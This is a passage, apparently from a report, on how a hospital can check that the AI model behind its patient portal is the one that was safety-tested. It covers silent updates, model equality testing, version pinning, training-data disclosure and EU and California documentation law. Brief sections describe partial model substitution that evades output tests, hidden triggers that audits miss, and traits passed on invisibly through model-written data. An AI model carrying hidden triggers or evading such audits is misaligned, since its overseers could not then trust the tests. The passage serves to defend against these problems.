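*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they occur. A supplier can change the model itself, by training it further or by *quantizing* it (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). It can also change the surrounding system, including the hidden instructions (the *system prompt*), the filters and the routing of requests. The same model can also behave differently through the API than in the developer's own chatbot. A change is a *silent update* if it materially affects what users see and the supplier doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and a date.

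Many such changes are improvements, and some close security holes. But the hospital's 500 graded answers came from the system as it was in March. If a stricter filter added in May blocks messages about taking too many tablets, the model's good overdose answers from March are now little evidence of how the system handles those messages.

### Tracing a safety evaluation to the model on sale

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study covers nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For each developer, the researchers took the latest public safety evaluation and tried to link it to the version customers were getting. They set three criteria: the evaluation had to give a unique identifier for the model it tested, the API had to still offer that identifier, and the document had to describe its methods well enough for an outsider to repeat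 the work.

They could not establish a complete link for any of the nine. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could request, but some of its dangerous-capability results were the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 reports detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". But customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document doesn't specify which dated version produced the scores.

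Matching names would not prove that the model in use is the one that was tested, because the supplier also sets the name that the API returns. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check that the weights, instructions and filters behind a name are the ones that were evaluated. Some names are meant to point to different models over time. DeepSeek kept "deepseek-chat" available for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine developers offer some versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently points to.

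One researcher did the scoring, and the other checked the evidence for it. They looked only at public information, so a large customer may learn more under contract. The study also measures disclosure rather than how often models change, so a developer that never changed its model could have failed. Linking the model in use to the model that was tested is technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available, so a tester can later confirm that the version is identical.

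### Model equality testing

Without such a code, a deployer can still compare the system's answers from two different times. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same probability distribution, with the null hypothesis that they do.

The hospital would choose 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each in March, with the randomness settings it plans to use. In June, it would collect another ten answers to each. It then needs a measure of distance between the two sets of 250. Gao and colleagues line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns plain text. The distance is

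D = (average match within March) + (average match within June) − 2 × (average match between March and June)

Suppose two March answers match at 14% of positions on average, two June answers match at 15%, and a March answer and a June answer match at 13%. Then D = 0.14 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.03. If nothing had changed, answers from different months would match as often as answers from the same month, and D would be close to zero.

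Even if the model had not changed, the distance D between the March and June answers would rarely be exactly zero, so the hospital needs a threshold. It can pool the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and compute D again. Repeating this 999 times shows how large D gets by chance. If four of the 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed 0.03, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%, and the hospital can reject the hypothesis that nothing changed. The test that shuffles exam questions uses the same logic.

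Gao and colleagues measured the test's *power*, the chance that it detects a real difference, on five open models that they had quantized or watermarked. With ten answers per prompt and a false positive rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. The test had much less power against a mild form of quantization that many providers regard as standard. It could usually detect further training on as few as 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It nearly always distinguished between two entirely different models, although its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

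Then they tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's released weights as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the Llama model it was supposed to serve about as much as that model differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers say they shared nothing with any provider before publication. These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the same companies today, but they show that a familiar name on an endpoint did not guarantee that its model matched the reference.

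Because a proprietary model's weights aren't released, the hospital can only compare the model's current answers with its answers from March. The test can show that the system has changed since March, but not whether the March system was the one in the developer's safety report.

A positive result also doesn't mean that the answers got worse. On coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between distance and the difference in accuracy. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If twelve monthly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46% at a 5% false positive rate and about 11% at a 1% rate.

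### Substitution of some requests

A reseller that wants to save money may send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It applies model equality testing to three of them. On maths and science questions, the endpoints that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones. The paper warns that a pass doesn't prove honest service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

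Partial substitution is much harder to detect, and the formula for D shows why. D is the square of a difference between averages. If a share f of requests goes to another model, the average moves by only f times the full difference, so

D for partial substitution = f² × D for full substitution

At f = 10%, a distance of 0.03 shrinks to 0.0003, which a test using 250 answers could easily miss. The same is true of a harmful change that affects only a few answers. For example, an update that made one answer in a thousand dangerous would be practically undetectable with this test.

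*API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unlikely under the advertised model. Legitimate differences in settings, such as more randomness or a default system prompt, tend to shift all the answers together, whereas partial substitution adds a few very unlikely ones. The paper reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few queries and outperforms a version of the distance test. But the method requires the advertised model's token probabilities, which the hospital probably can't get.

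Other methods also depend on access. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that detects changes as small as a single step of further training, but only at endpoints that return token probabilities. LLMmap, a tool that needs only text, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight specially written queries, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026). The same overview cites a study by Cai and colleagues, which concluded that tests of outputs are unreliable against subtle substitutions. The hospital can expect to notice a crude swap but would probably miss a small one that the supplier was determined to hide.

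### The API and the product

A test can also go wrong on the day it is run if the testers and the users reach the model by different routes. A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections was about this. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of how seven AI products answered voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's.

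The US broadcaster NPR covered the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic told NPR that the testers had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's story.

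Both statements may be true. The safeguards may differ without affecting ordinary questions about deadlines, or the comparison may have been too small to show a difference. With 100 answers by each route and an error rate of about a third, the margin of error on the difference would be 13 percentage points. The testers described their comparison as internal, so outsiders can't tell how small a difference it could have detected. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to improve replies to people who ask for voting advice, so the two routes differ in at least one respect.

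The hospital's portal will use the API, so a test through the API is the right one. Safeguards that exist only in the developer's chatbot won't protect the hospital's patients. Pharmacists who try out the chatbot at home are testing a different system. They can't easily find out how different, because none of the seven developers in *Silent Updates* that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

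The same model can also behave differently through different APIs. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply. A hospital that plans to run an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud, as Vanderbilt Health does, should therefore test it there, with the hospital's own instructions, documents and filters in place.

### Keeping the results current

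The easiest precaution is *version pinning*, which means requesting a fixed, dated version instead of a general name that always refers to the latest release. Five of the nine developers document names that customers can pin. A hospital that pins a version misses any improvements in newer ones, including better safety behaviour. The filters, instructions and numerical precision can still change under a pinned name, and none of the nine developers ties its content policy to a particular version. The hospital could instead run an open model on its own computers, which would keep the weights fixed, but it would need the hardware and staff and could not choose a model that is available only through an API.

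Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. Two hospitals using the model, one through each supplier, would have had deadlines almost five months apart for replacing it.

To find out whether a change has made the answers worse, the hospital needs a *regression set*, a fixed set of questions with agreed standards for a good answer, which it reruns after every change. Because the questions stay the same, the pharmacists can compare the old and new verdicts on each one. Suppose 12 of 300 answers were wrong in March. In June, 5 of those 12 are right, but 16 others have become wrong, for a total of 23 wrong answers. If the 21 changed verdicts were equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would go from right to wrong only 1.3% of the time. Comparing only the overall error rates, 4% and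 7.7%, would be less conclusive, because the margin of error is about as large as the difference.

Some verdicts will change just because the model's answers vary, so the pharmacists should first run the set twice on the same version to count these changes. They should also read every new failure, because one wrong answer about an overdose may justify rejecting an update that improved the total score.

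At two minutes an answer, grading 300 answers takes ten hours. Model equality testing needs no grading, so the hospital can run it often and rerun the regression set when the answers have shifted or the supplier announces a change. A fixed set can't reveal errors on topics it doesn't cover, such as a drug approved since March, and even a model that answers all 300 questions correctly could have a failure rate of 1%. The hospital should add new questions regularly but report results on the original ones separately, so that it can still compare them over time.

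A *notice clause* in the contract covers changes that tests might miss. *Silent Updates* proposes rules for regulators, which a deployer could adapt for this clause. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Any change to a component, such as a filter, a system prompt or the routing, would have to be disclosed within a fixed period. The last rule is the easiest to put in a contract, because the supplier knows when it has replaced a filter and nobody has to agree on what counts as a large shift.

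A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause. The clause also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which the supplier can disclose afterwards, and it fails if the company that supplies the underlying model doesn't tell the portal's vendor about changes. The contract should also state that the hospital may test the service. Six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or have broader terms against competing products that could plausibly cover it. Developers are unlikely to enforce these terms against a hospital checking a tool it has bought, but written permission would be safer.

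How much to retest can depend on what changed. After a new filter, the hospital might rerun the regression set and review the messages that the filter now blocks. A new model calls for fresh cases and another silent run while the old version still answers patients, which is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version available long enough. Supporting a claim that fewer than one answer in a thousand is dangerous would take another twelve weeks of questions, so 60 days' notice would be too short.

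## What would knowledge of the training data add to testing?

A supplier that agrees to announce its changes might also agree to disclose something about its training data. How much this would help the hospital depends on how detailed the disclosure is and how closely a model's training data determines its behaviour. Researchers can study the second question using open models, whose training data anyone can download and search.

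### Four levels of knowledge

| Level | What the hospital would have | What it could infer | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | A page or two on the sources, the dates and, for a risk score, the outcome it predicts | Which recent warnings the model has probably missed; whether the outcome is the one the hospital cares about | How much text there is on any subject |
| Composition statistics | Shares of the data by language, subject, source and year | Which languages, groups and topics need extra test questions | Whether the text on a particular drug is plentiful, current or correct |
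| Searchable index | Every document that a search for a drug turns up | Whether the new dose appears, and how many copies of the old one surround it | Documents the search misses; what the model learned from those it finds |
| Full data | All the text, ideally in training order | How the data differs from the hospital's own cases; with enough computing power, what happens if the data changes | How the finished model behaves |

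A prose summary of the training data can raise a serious doubt, as a later example shows. Composition statistics are more precise but still coarse. If 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token collection is medical, the model trained on 10 billion medical tokens, but only a few thousand of them may concern a drug approved last year.

Testers can use an index to answer questions about that drug, but they need to check the results. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) indexed the 97 million web documents that make up the pretraining data of nanochat, a family of small open models. They took 3,610 real questions from Google users and retrieved the 100 best-matching documents for each. For 73.9% of the questions, at least one document contained the answer's wording. A language model then checked whether the passages answered the questions, which reduced the share to 66.2% of all questions. About one in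 ten of the apparent matches was a coincidence, such as a page that contained the answer "Rihanna" but mentioned the singer in an unrelated context.

Searching the training data for more of an entity's names also brings in more irrelevant passages, because different things can share a name. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team, and in medical text "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or morphine sulphate. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a search accepted any of an entity's known names, the share of results about the right entity fell to 27% as the search went deeper. Gottesman and colleagues' own index, which links each mention to a specific entity, kept that share above 97%, but they built it for Wikipedia, where human editors had already linked many of the names.

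With the full training data, testers could do every kind of analysis, but only by computer. A person reading 10 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would need more than 50,000 years.

### How often a fact appears

The most direct use of an index is to count the documents that answer a test question. Gu and colleagues grouped the questions in *NanoKnow* by how many of the retrieved documents answered them. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents as on questions with five or fewer. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered at most 1.4% of the questions correctly, so frequency could make little difference to their accuracy.

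Supplying a passage with the answer raised the best model's accuracy on the Google questions from 28% to 53% and made accuracy depend less on frequency, though some dependence remained. On a second set of questions, based on Wikipedia passages, the same model received the relevant passage each time. It was right 78% of the time if the answer was also in its training data and 74% if it wasn't. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy more. One 1.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 49% to 45% when one irrelevant passage followed the useful one, and to 38% when four did. If the portal retrieves current leaflets for each question, the hospital may therefore gain more from checking which leaflets it retrieves than from counting documents in the pretraining data.

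In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, simple factual questions about people, organisations and other entities. Across individual questions, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of how often the entity appeared in the pretraining data was between 0.15 and 0.22, which accounts for only 2% to 5% of the variation in accuracy.

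This seems to conflict with a doubling of accuracy, but the two results are compatible. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions about rare drugs correctly and 40% of questions about common ones, with equal numbers of each. The correlation between being common and being answered correctly is then

r = (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.5 / √(0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.22

How often a topic appears in the training data can greatly affect a model's average accuracy on a group of questions and still be a poor guide to its accuracy on any one of them. The hospital could use a list of rarely mentioned drugs to decide which drugs to test the model on, but it could not safely approve or reject the model's answers about a drug based on whether that drug is on the list.

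It also matters which passages are counted. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and compared several ways of predicting which questions the models would answer correctly. The best predictor was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The models were right on 66% of questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, compared with 7.4% of all questions. For an interaction between a blood thinner and a painkiller, the hospital should therefore count the documents that name both drugs. It would still need to read some of them, because the count includes documents that give the wrong advice.

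A model may also get a fact right when a question uses one name and wrong when it uses another. In a preliminary test of a 12-billion-parameter model by Nishida and colleagues, changing only the name in a question affected whether the answer was correct in 23.7% of cases. Small spelling changes did little harm, while abbreviations and alternative names did more. Patients often use a brand name where the leaflet uses the generic one. Testers could check for this problem with real portal messages, without knowing the training data.

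### Matching the data to the task

If frequency matters, a developer should be able to improve a model by choosing data that resembles the intended task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, tests this with more than 500 models. The method scores web documents by their similarity to sample questions from chosen benchmarks and keeps the top-scoring tenth of the text. To reach the same average score on ten benchmarks, models trained on data from the best existing filters needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computation as models trained on this selection.

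For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 64.8% to 66.5%. The effect was much larger when the researchers selected text to resemble a single benchmark. They trained two models of the same size on the same amount of text, using text that resembled MMLU (academic and professional questions) for one and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) for the other.

| Data selected to resemble | Score on MMLU | Score on LAMBADA |
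|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| LAMBADA | 26.2% | 75.5% |

Guessing on MMLU would give 25%, so the second model had learned almost nothing that the test could measure. Data selection can also make a model worse at other tasks. The model that averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks averaged 44.2% on 39 others, compared with 46.3% for the model trained on data from a standard filter. A supplier that selects text resembling medical exams may produce a model that does better on those exams but is slightly worse at understanding a patient's rambling message.

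Evidence from released models is less encouraging. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 popular models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. The models were small classifiers that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. Developers had disclosed the training datasets for only about 15% of them. Within that group, some models trained on a different kind of text from the test's did better than models trained on the same kind. Kadasi and colleagues caution that this comparison may not be conclusive, because they didn't know what most of the models had been trained on.

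The Apple researchers varied the data and held nearly everything else fixed, so any difference in scores came from the data. The models on Hugging Face also differed in their underlying model, their size and the skill of whoever trained them, and any of these could outweigh the benefit of well-matched training data. A hospital comparing two commercial assistants faces the same kinds of differences. If one supplier used more medical text, that is a reason to test its assistant, but the other may still give better answers.

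Testing the Hugging Face models directly revealed more. On 1,000 newly labelled Reddit comments, their average F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.41. The developers who reported an F1 score had claimed an average of 0.74, on data they chose themselves. Model quality doesn't account for all of the shortfall, since many of the models were built for languages other than English and the people labelling the comments often disagreed.

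### How far small models stand in for large ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the hospital's, because repeatedly training a large model on altered data costs too much. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked how well one small-scale result carried over. They studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is much smaller but appears about three times as often in the data they used.

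They trained models with 163 million parameters and examined them at many points during training. At first, the models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. Later they favoured a position in the question, such as the country named first. They started to choose by size only after that, and only if the data contained enough examples of the task. When these examples made up 0.01% of the text, the models never learned to compare sizes. At 0.1% they did, and at 1% they skipped the middle stage.

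Chan and colleagues also evened out how often each country appeared in the training data. The early preference for familiar names became weaker, and the models learned the task sooner. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is evidence of cause and effect, although selecting different documents also changed the subjects covered.

They then examined saved versions of the OLMo 2 models from different points in training. The stages appeared in the same order in models of up to 32 billion parameters. But on country size, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never got past the second stage, while the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models learned the task. All four had trained on the same mixture of text, though not the same amount. The small experiment predicted the order of the stages, but a deployer could not have used it to tell which of the four models would answer correctly.

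Other results don't settle how frequency effects change with model size. In Nishida and colleagues' tests, the correlation between frequency and accuracy fell from 0.21 in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.15 in the largest, but rose from 0.18 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.22 in the largest. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models learned more of the common facts and hardly any more of the rare ones, but their largest model had only 1 billion parameters. A commercial assistant is probably still less reliable on rarely mentioned drugs, but the hospital can't estimate its error rate from any of these studies.

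### What the data reveals and a test can miss

Knowledge of the data is most useful when a test would miss the same thing the model misses. A clear example is a risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with the health records and costs of nearly 50,000 patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

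The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But US health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, by about $1,800 a year in these records. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A hospital that checked the score against costs would have found little wrong, no matter how many patients it included, because the test would have used the same flawed stand-in as the training data.

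One line in a prose summary saying that the score predicts cost would have given a careful buyer reason to worry, but it would not have shown how many patients were affected. Finding that out took the scores and the health records, which a hospital using such a tool already has. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that ranking patients fairly by illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients also had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, and this excess fell by 84% in a version that the researchers worked on with the developer, which predicted both health and cost.

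The training data and the test can also both include too little about the same group of patients. If patients on dialysis send 0.5% of portal questions, a test of 500 questions will include only two or three from them. If statistics showed that the training data contains little about dialysis, the pharmacists would know to collect more of these questions. They could also decide this from their own patient list, since they know that kidney disease changes many doses.

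Training records can also expose an input that leaks the outcome, as antibiotics did in the first Epic Sepsis Model. The leak may raise the model's score in a test on old records, because those records contain the same input.

Finally, the data can help explain a failure. Suppose the assistant keeps giving last year's dose of a blood thinner. If an index of the training data shows 4,000 documents with the old dose and 30 with the new one, supplying the current leaflet with each question is a sensible remedy. If most documents already give the new dose, the fault may lie in post-training or in the hospital's own instructions. The hospital can check whether outdated documents are the problem without an index, by adding the leaflet and asking again. But an index could point to other drugs with the same problem before a patient asks about them. Testing may miss those drugs, because a test of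 500 questions, each about a drug picked at random from 1,000, has only a 39% chance of including any particular one.

Testing, in turn, reveals much that the training data can't. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did far worse than the models alone, and no one could have predicted that gap from the training data. Evaluators also have to test the running system to find out that a filter blocks messages about overdoses or that the portal retrieves the wrong leaflet.

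### What even the full data leaves open

Even a complete copy of the training data would not be enough to determine what a model has learned. The OLMo 2 results show that models trained on the same mixture can differ in whether they learn a task. Models trained on different data can also perform alike. In the Apple experiments, two selection methods agreed on only 32% of the documents they ranked highest, yet the resulting models had nearly the same average scores. Two other selections agreed on 47% and produced models with different strengths, although the greater overlap would have suggested more similar models.

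A model trained on text written by another model can pick up a trait that someone inspecting the text would not see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls, provided both had started from the same base model.

Such borrowing is now routine. In their June 2026 audit, *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min used AI agents to trace the datasets and other models that contributed to four unusually well-documented releases. They confirmed 1,060 links, more than three times as many as any general-purpose AI system found when given the same task. Some chains were eight links long. For each release, 75% to 82% of the links led to another organisation's work.

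In a wider count of 1,654 links between models, only 28 involved reusing a model's weights, while 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it. For example, the small open model SmolLM3 trained on mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier that had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. Llama's ratings therefore affected which pages SmolLM3 saw, although SmolLM3's documentation doesn't name Llama as a source. The full training data would contain the pages that passed the filter but not the ones that Llama's ratings had helped to exclude.

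These counts are a minimum, because Adhikesaven and colleagues could trace only what developers had publicly declared. A proprietary model may have just as many links, with almost none of them declared. According to the researchers, even the developers of the four releases did not know about some of the links.

This matters to a hospital that wants one model to answer patients and a second to catch overdoses the first misses. This works best if the two models' errors are unrelated, which buying them from different companies does not guarantee. In the audit, Alibaba's Qwen models had directly contributed to the training of 167 models and datasets. Two assistants that learned from the same Qwen-written examples might misread the same message. The hospital can check by giving both models the same few hundred overdose messages and counting how many both miss.

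### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders need more than black-box access for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction, and they have to guess which ones matter. They may never see failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as those set off by hidden triggers. A tester who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model behaved well or a filter caught its mistake. If the test data shares a bias with the training data, the tests can miss that bias. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

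On this view, information about a model's development makes tests better. Auditors who know the training data can aim questions at its gaps and trace a failure to the decision that caused it. Casper and colleagues also argue that developers can share this information despite the need for secrecy, because measures such as controlled interfaces, secure rooms for inspection and legal duties on the auditor can limit leaks.

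In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that people want an audit to show what a system does, and that training data alone can't show this. Behaviour also depends on how the developer trained the model and what surrounds it in use. Queries test the system itself, and they let auditors apply one test to many developers' products without exposing trade secrets or the private records that training data may contain. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum that auditors should get. They compare an audit to a hypothesis test, in which the claim being tested helps determine what further access auditors need.

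The two positions are closer than they sound, because Casper and colleagues want data in addition to queries, and Cen and Alur allow for more than queries when the claim requires it. The evidence favours Cen and Alur on whether data can replace testing, since similar datasets produced different models and different datasets produced similar ones. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on faults that nobody has thought to look for, and the cost-based risk score shows how easily a large test can miss one.

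Which argument matters more to the hospital depends on what it wants to claim. A random sample of graded answers can support the claim that fewer than 1% of ordinary portal questions get a dangerous answer, whatever the training data contained. But no sample of ordinary questions can support the claim that the model has no hidden trigger. Even the full training data would help with that only if someone recognised the harmful documents among billions of harmless ones.

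### Querying data without receiving it

Developers have reasons not to share their training data, including copyright, personal information and competition, but an outsider may not need a copy. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pile dataset, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, have run a trial in which outsiders query a private dataset that stays with its owner.

OpenMined's software sends the analysis to the data. The outsider first receives mock data with the same structure as the real data and uses it to write and debug a program. The owner reviews the program, runs it on the real data, and releases only the result. The hospital's pharmacists could ask how many documents mention both the blood thinner and the painkiller, how many give the old dose, and how much of the health text is in Vietnamese. The answers would be a few numbers, which reveal much less than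 the documents.

This would give the hospital most of the benefits of an index, along with the same search errors, which would be harder to check for because the owner might not let anyone read the matching passages. The hospital would also have to trust that the owner had run the program on the model's actual training data, unless an independent party or a technical safeguard could confirm it. The owner would also have to consider the queries together, because someone who asks for the number of letters from a clinic, and then for the number that don't mention a certain patient, can subtract one from the other and learn whether that patient is in the data. Adding a little random noise to each count would make this harder and would hardly affect a pharmacist who only needs to know whether there are 30 documents or 4,000.

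## What do the documents deployers receive say about training data?

Few outsiders can query a private dataset yet, so a hospital has to rely mostly on what the developer has written about a model's training data. This *data documentation* can cover the sources, composition and dates of the data, how the developer filtered it, and any known gaps.

### Datasheets and model cards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a *datasheet*, like the one that accompanies an electronic component. The dataset's creators would record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, and who maintains it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which describe a trained model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups of people and under different conditions.

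A deployer can reweight those separate results to match its own patients. Suppose a card reports errors on 1% of questions from people under 65 and 4% of questions from older people, and 30% of the developer's test questions came from the older group. The overall error rate on the test is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%. If 60% of a hospital's questions come from older people, it should expect an error rate of 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4% = 2.8%, provided the rate within each age group is the same at the hospital.

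Mitchell and colleagues were less demanding about training data. They accepted that a developer might be unable to describe it in detail, but asked for at least a breakdown of the groups it covers.

Even public datasets often come without the details that matter for judging a model's fitness. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets against questions drawn largely from datasheets. It found that 92% of the pages described the individual records, but only 53% explained how the creators had gathered them and 19% gave the period of collection. Only two pages named a use the dataset was unsuitable for. The check dates from 2023 or earlier and did not cover accompanying papers, so it may understate what a reader could find today.

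### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. Twenty of the indicators concern data: 12 cover how the company acquired it, 3 how it was processed, and 5 its properties, such as the mix of languages and subjects. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The average total was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies.

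No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on. The hospital therefore can't expect a developer's documents to show whether the pharmacy exam was in the model's training data.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses tended to disclose more. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI fell in a middle group that averaged 36. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 even though they all release their models' weights, so releasing weights did not guarantee openness about other matters. But companies earn points on the index for disclosing a fact whether or not it is reassuring, and many of the points are for matters such as energy use. A high score suggests that a supplier's documents are worth reading, but it isn't a reason to trust the supplier's model with patients.

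A review for German public bodies found similar gaps. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, assessed 39 models for Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing company. Only 7 came with full documentation of how the developer selected and cleaned the data. They also tested the models on German-language tasks such as summarising documents, and no model was best on every criterion. An agency that chose on documentation alone could end up with a model that is worse at summarising.

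Models with downloadable weights nearly always come with some documentation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the cards included some safety information. Much of this information was general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, with no explanation of how the developer had tested for it. Developers also rarely disclosed which other models had written or filtered the training text. More popular models did not have fuller cards, so a hospital can't assume that a model with many downloads is well documented.

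### What EU and California law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve points. The table groups both laws' requirements by subject.

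| Subject | EU public summary | California summary | Does it bear on fitness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets by name; the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume | Sources or owners of the datasets | Partly; an analyst can search a named public dataset |
| Purpose | – | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Yes, if the purpose is specific |
| Amount | A broad size band | Number of data points, in ranges | Hardly |
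| Kinds of content | Types of content and languages | Types of data points | Yes, if the description is detailed |
| Dates | Latest date of collection; period of web scraping | Period of collection; when the developer first used the data | Yes |
| Cleaning | Removal of illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and which models wrote it | Whether the developer used it | Partly; models can pass on errors |
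| Rights | Licensed data; respect for owners' opt-outs | Copyright, trademark or patent protection; purchase or licence | No, mainly copyright |
| Personal data | Use of data from the developer's own users | Personal information; aggregate consumer information | No, mainly privacy |

Four of California's twelve points concern only rights or privacy. The EU summary has a similar focus, since the Act describes it as a way for people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. A publisher can look for its own website in the summary, but a pharmacist learns less from it because neither law specifically requires disclosure of the share of medical text or the date of the drug information.

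Some of the useful entries are also too coarse. For text, the middle size band in the EU template runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in the same band could differ ten-thousandfold in the amount of text they were trained on. The list of domains ranks them by volume, so a medicines regulator's website, with a few thousand short leaflets, could be missing from it even if the developer had collected every page.

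The hospital could learn more from the entry on cleaning. A developer that removes pages about poisons to prevent misuse may also remove advice on treating an overdose. If the summary mentions such a filter, the pharmacists have a reason to write more overdose questions. A statement that the developer filtered its data "for quality and safety" would be too vague to suggest this.

Article 53 also requires developers to give more information to companies that build a model into their own systems, including the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer curated it. A European hospital that builds its own portal on a model's API could qualify. A hospital that buys a finished portal would depend on the portal's vendor to pass the information on. Developers may protect their trade secrets. Most developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this information, though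 they must still publish the summary. The EU's AI Office can request more, including the number of data points, their main characteristics, and the developer's measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias.

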